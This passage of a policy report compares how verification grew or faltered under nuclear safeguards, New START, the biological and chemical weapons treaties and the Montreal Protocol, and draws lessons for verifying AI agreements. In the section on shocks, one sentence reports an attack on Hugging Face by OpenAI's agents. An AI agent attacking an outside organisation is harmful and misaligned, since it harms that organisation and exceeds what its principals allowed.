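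The chemical treaty did gain one new power in June 2018, when its members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation that runs it name those responsible for chemical attacks. The vote followed gas attacks in Syria and the poisoning of a former Russian spy in England, and Russia opposed the change. The members had found a way to investigate Syria without a challenge inspection.

### How New START lost its inspections

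American and Russian inspection arrangements began to loosen well before New START expired. The 1991 START treaty let American inspectors constantly monitor Russia's mobile missile plant at Votkinsk from outside. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that the George W. Bush administration agreed to end this monitoring, and Russia refused to restore it. Russia instead had to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant, so that American satellites could watch. START expired in December 2009, more than a year before New START took effect, and inspections lapsed in between.

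New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. The two governments agreed to stop inspections when Covid-19 spread in 2020. In 2022 the United States tried to restart them, and Russia refused. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sharing data but promised to keep to the limits.

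American officials still had satellites, which can count missile silos but not the warheads inside a missile. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START*, the State Department detected no breakout from the limits, but for three years in a row it could not confirm that Russia was obeying the warhead limit. If Russia had added one warhead to each of 150 missiles, the increase would have equaled about a tenth of the permitted total, with no change visible from above. Inspections had covered roughly this kind of gap.

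New START allowed a single five-year extension, which the parties used in 2021 (Arms Control Association, *New START on the Brink*). It therefore expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe the limits informally for another year, but Washington never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). American officials wanted a new treaty that would also cover Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal, and China refused to take part. Russia said it would respect the old limits for as long as the United States did. At the end of September, talks on a replacement had still not begun (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

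### Tighter rules on self-reported data

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, first required industrial countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. These gases were then common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1990 the members agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. They later added other gases, including a group of climate-warming CFC substitutes in 2016.

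Checking changed much less than the rules did. Governments report their own production and trade, and a committee reviews late reports and breaches. The treaty has no international inspectors like those of the nuclear agency. Its members could tighten the rules anyway because chemical companies found substitutes, which made compliance cheaper, and because trade restrictions on countries outside the treaty made it costly to stay out.

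Self-reports could also be checked, because CFCs mix through the whole atmosphere and scientists measure them from stations around the world. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter after 2012, or some 13,000 tonnes a year, although countries were reporting almost no production. A year later another team traced a large part of the rise to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Scientists had therefore detected a violation of that size in about five years, without inspecting a factory or learning anything about one beyond the gas it released. A hidden training run releases nothing comparable, so an AI agreement based on self-reporting would lack this check.

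### The cases side by side

| Agreement | Checking at the start | What changed | Time taken | What triggered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | One reactor in 1959 | All declared material in 1972; places beyond declared sites from 1997 | 13 years, then 25 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty; Iraq's hidden programme |
| US-Soviet missile limits | Satellites only, 1972 | Inspectors in 1987, and for long-range missiles in 1991 | 15 years, then 4 | A new Soviet view of secrecy |
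| Threshold Test Ban | Remote measurement, 1974 | Measurement at the test site, 1990 | 16 years | Better relations and joint experiments |
| Biological weapons | None, 1972 | Voluntary declarations | No inspectors after 54 years | Several shocks, which produced only talks |
| Chemical weapons | Routine and challenge inspections, 1997 | Power to name attackers, 2018 | 21 years | Gas attacks in Syria |
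| New START | Inspections and data exchange, 2011 | Inspections stopped in 2020, data in 2023; expiry in 2026 | 9 to 15 years | Covid-19, then the war in Ukraine |
| Montreal Protocol | Self-reported data, 1987 | Much stricter rules, similar checks | Under 3 years for the first tightening | New science and cheaper substitutes |

### Shallow agreements and high compliance

Governments obey most of their treaties most of the time, and some scholars took this as a sign that enforcement matters little. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued instead that governments mostly sign shallow agreements, which are easy to obey. They defined an agreement's depth as how far it moves a country from what it would have done anyway. A good record with shallow agreements is weak evidence of how governments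 would behave under a demanding one, because the deeper the agreement, the more a member gains by cheating and the stronger the enforcement has to be.

Under Parshall's rule for a rational cheat, a 9 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating when the gain is a tenth of the penalty, but an 80 per cent chance is needed when the gain is four times the penalty. A weak check can therefore deter all cheating under a shallow rule and fail as soon as the rule begins to bind.

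The Biological Weapons Convention fits this account well because it was shallow for one superpower and deep for the other. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, so it had to change little to comply. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons and cheated on a large scale. The intermediate-range missile treaty was deep for both, since it required them to destroy nearly 2,700 missiles, and it provided for inspections. Both countries appear to have kept to New START's central limits after inspections stopped partly because neither saw an urgent need to exceed them.

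The Montreal Protocol is harder to dismiss as shallow. Its rules went well beyond what most governments had planned in 1987, and countries tightened them without inspectors. Downs and his colleagues could answer that substitutes had made each new step cheap by the time countries took it. That may be right, but nobody can observe what a government would have done without a treaty, so almost any success can be called shallow after the fact.

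The theory gives reason for caution in interpreting early results from AI agreements. If Washington and Beijing report incidents faithfully for several years, they will have shown that they can keep a promise that demands little of them, but not that either would obey a limit on training under equally light checks.

### Gradual deepening

Baker argues for starting small, because the strongest verification systems for nuclear non-proliferation, missile limits and test bans all replaced weaker ones. A limited system creates legal powers and precedents, and it lets governments learn, while the stakes are low, that they can tolerate inspections. He therefore recommends an incomplete verification system for AI, with gaps that governments can close quickly once they want to.

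Nuclear safeguards are the clearest example of a weakly verified agreement growing stronger. The International Atomic Energy Agency's early visits to single reactors gave it staff, measuring methods and accounting rules that it later used in whole countries. Carlson and colleagues think it fortunate that the agency had some 20 years to build this foundation before it had to deal with the violations uncovered in the 1990s. The treaty on long-range missiles also fits, because it borrowed inspection methods from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and followed it within four years.

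The link between satellite verification in 1972 and on-site inspection in 1987 is much weaker. The earlier agreements gave neither country any practice in receiving inspectors, and Gallagher's account suggests that the agreements weakened support for arms control in the United States. A joint commission for discussing disputes did survive from that period. But verification did not grow steadily stronger between 1972 and 1987, a period that included a decade of quarrels and a change of leaders in Moscow.

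Baker's observation also needs a comparison group. If most verification systems begin weak, then most strong ones will have had weak predecessors, whether or not starting weak helps. Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention has stayed weak for over half a century. The American-Russian system became less intrusive after START, and no further step is in sight.

### Interests that protect a weak system

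A weak arrangement can also give people reasons to oppose strengthening it. Members get the reputation of belonging with little inconvenience, companies build their business around the exemptions, and officials treat any addition as a new concession and expect something in return. From the early 1970s, countries with little nuclear material could suspend most of their safeguards duties, and the International Atomic Energy Agency did not change the standard text of that exemption until 2005. Brazil's resistance to the Additional Protocol looks similar, since Brazil is defending the bargain its government accepted.

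Industry sometimes supported stronger agreements and sometimes resisted them. American chemical manufacturers helped design and test the chemical treaty's inspections and urged the Senate to approve it. American drug companies distrusted visits under the biological protocol because they feared losing trade secrets. Chemical companies that had opposed limits on CFCs became more willing to accept them once they had substitutes to sell. In these cases, industry's position depended more on whether companies expected to lose secrets or gain a market than on the strength of the first agreement.

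This theory explains New START poorly. Military officers and diplomats on both sides valued the data, but they could not keep the inspections going against their presidents' wishes. Perkovich describes a related problem in the United States, where winning military and congressional support for arms control usually means funding weapons that the deal does not limit, which becomes expensive if every renewal requires it.

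In AI, light audits could quickly gain defenders if companies used them as evidence of their own safety. But Accenture, which has invested heavily in embedded evaluation, and the firms that build network taps and meters would profit from rules that require such checks. They would have a reason to seek more checking, though perhaps not more independent checking.

### What shocks did and did not change

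Mayhew (2023) finds that much of the change in nuclear safeguards came in reaction to events. Iraq's programme is the main example. Some improvements came without a scandal, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency's redesign of its inspections around whole countries in the 2000s. But a committee that the agency's board set up in 2005 to strengthen safeguards further ended two years later without agreeing on any recommendations.

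However, shocks do not reliably produce stronger checks. The Sverdlovsk leak, Yeltsin's admission and the anthrax letters exposed the danger of biological weapons, but the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. After Iraq, the nuclear agency had a permanent staff who could draft remedies, a board that could adopt some of them by itself, and an obvious fault to repair, since its inspectors had not been looking for undeclared sites. The biological convention had no permanent staff until 2006, when its members created an office of three people. The American government also concluded that inspectors could not have found the Soviet cheating.

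The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is probably the closest AI has come to such a shock. Within a few months, Anthropic had let in embedded evaluators, and Washington and Beijing had agreed on an incident channel. Neither step lets one government check the other. There was no international body that could turn the alarm into an obligation, as the nuclear agency's board did in 1992.

### How far seven cases can be trusted

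The treaties in the table are famous ones, not a random sample. The table also omits agreements that failed before signature, such as the freeze on missile numbers proposed in 1964. Counting how many weakly verified agreements grew stronger would therefore not give the odds that the next one will.

Cause and effect are hard to separate because governments accept weak checks where they are unwilling to accept strong ones, and the same unwillingness may keep the checks weak afterwards. If the Biological Weapons Convention had required inspectors in 1972, there would probably have been no convention, so its later history cannot show that a weak start was a mistake. Membership figures for the Additional Protocol have a similar bias. Carlson and colleagues counted 54 countries with the protocol in force in 2020, out of 63 with nuclear plants and full safeguards agreements. Countries with nothing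 to hide sign most readily, so the total overstates how much risk the stronger checks have removed.

Comparing changes within a single case helps a little. In the test-ban dispute, the treaty and its limit stayed the same, while the governments' confidence in the measurements rose after the joint experiments. But relations between the two countries were also improving, so the same experiments might have achieved nothing if they had been held in 1982.

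### Features that went with strengthening

| Feature | Where checks or rules grew stronger | Where it was not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Review dates | Safeguards, after two years; Montreal Protocol, at least every four years from 1990 | Biological weapons, with a conference about every five years |
| A technical body | The nuclear agency's staff; Montreal's scientific and economic panels | Chemical weapons: a large inspectorate, but no challenge inspections |
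| Joint trials | Threshold Test Ban; field trials before the Additional Protocol | Trial visits to laboratories before the biological protocol |
| A right to ask for more | Special inspections, which the board reaffirmed in 1992 | North Korea's refusal; challenge inspections |
| Changes without new signatures | Sampling and unannounced visits under old safeguards agreements; faster cuts under the Montreal Protocol | A member can still refuse or withdraw |

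Scheduled reviews helped strengthen agreements when the reviewing body could make binding changes. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds vote can speed up the cuts for a gas the treaty already controls, and the change binds every member without new ratification. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention meet just as regularly but decide by consensus, so a single government can block a change. A review clause in an AI agreement would be much more useful with two-thirds voting than with consensus, although rivals would be reluctant to let others outvote them.

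Reviews also help keep agreements from weakening over time. Perkovich points out that if the military balance shifts after a deal, the disadvantaged side gains a reason to cheat or leave. Russia may have seen the intermediate-range missile treaty this way. In AI, where the balance could shift within months, fixed limits would soon suit only one side.

Joint trials were most useful when the two sides disagreed about what an instrument could measure. They settled an argument over yields that diplomats could not, and they let each side use the method it trusted. Some of this work can start before governments agree on anything. In 1986 an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site, two years before the official experiments. Tests of power meters and network taps on each side's equipment could serve the same purpose for AI.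 Trials cannot help much when a government objects to the limit itself.

The nuclear agency's right to ask for more access gave it little access in practice, but it made refusal informative. When North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, the agency's board could treat the refusal as a breach and report it to the Security Council. Without that right, North Korea could have refused without breaking any rule. The right helped expose the problem but did not stop North Korea from testing a bomb in 2006.

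Treaties also need a way to respond to cheating without collapsing. Egel and Vaynman note that the Open Skies Treaty, which let members photograph one another's territory from aircraft, gave the United States useful information about Russian activity in Ukraine in 2014 despite Russian violations of the treaty. They favour designs that penalise a violation while leaving the agreement and its monitoring in place.

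### Whether AI allows the time

The waits in these histories ran from three years to several decades, but much of that time was spent in disputes or inaction. Designing and testing a check was often fairly quick.

| Step | Time it took |
|---|---|
| From agreeing on joint nuclear measurements to the first test, 1987–88 | 8 months |
| Negotiating safeguards on all declared nuclear material, 1970–71 | 9 months |
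| From signing the Montreal Protocol to its first tightening | 2 years 9 months |
| From agreeing on joint nuclear measurements to ratifying the test limit | 3 years |
| From the exposure of Iraq's programme to the model Additional Protocol | 6 years |
| From the model Additional Protocol to 137 countries applying it | 27 years |

In Gan's main example, cooperation on a pause lasts about 19 months before the shrinking response window ends it. Only the first two steps would fit in that period, and neither put a new check into force. The negotiators of the 1970 safeguards also already had a decade of practice.

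Six years passed between the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program and the Additional Protocol, which would be a very long time in AI. If algorithms improve as fast as MIRI's draft assumes, a cluster of 16 H100s could six years from now match in one day a training run that would take it two years today. If the parties to an agreement waited for a disaster and then negotiated stronger checks as slowly as in the 1990s, they would be trying to control hardware that outsiders have no reliable way of finding.

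The delay would be shorter if the first agreement already contained the later steps. The parties could specify the heavier checks that come next, test the equipment while the light checks are running, and set a date for the heavier checks to begin unless everyone votes to postpone them. If the parties made no further decision, the agreement would get stronger instead of expiring as New START did.

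The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a default of this kind for penalties. If a party complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions returned after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month despite Russian and Chinese objections. More than a year later, inspectors still could not enter the bombed sites. A default can restore a penalty without the target's consent, but inspections still require cooperation from someone inside the country.
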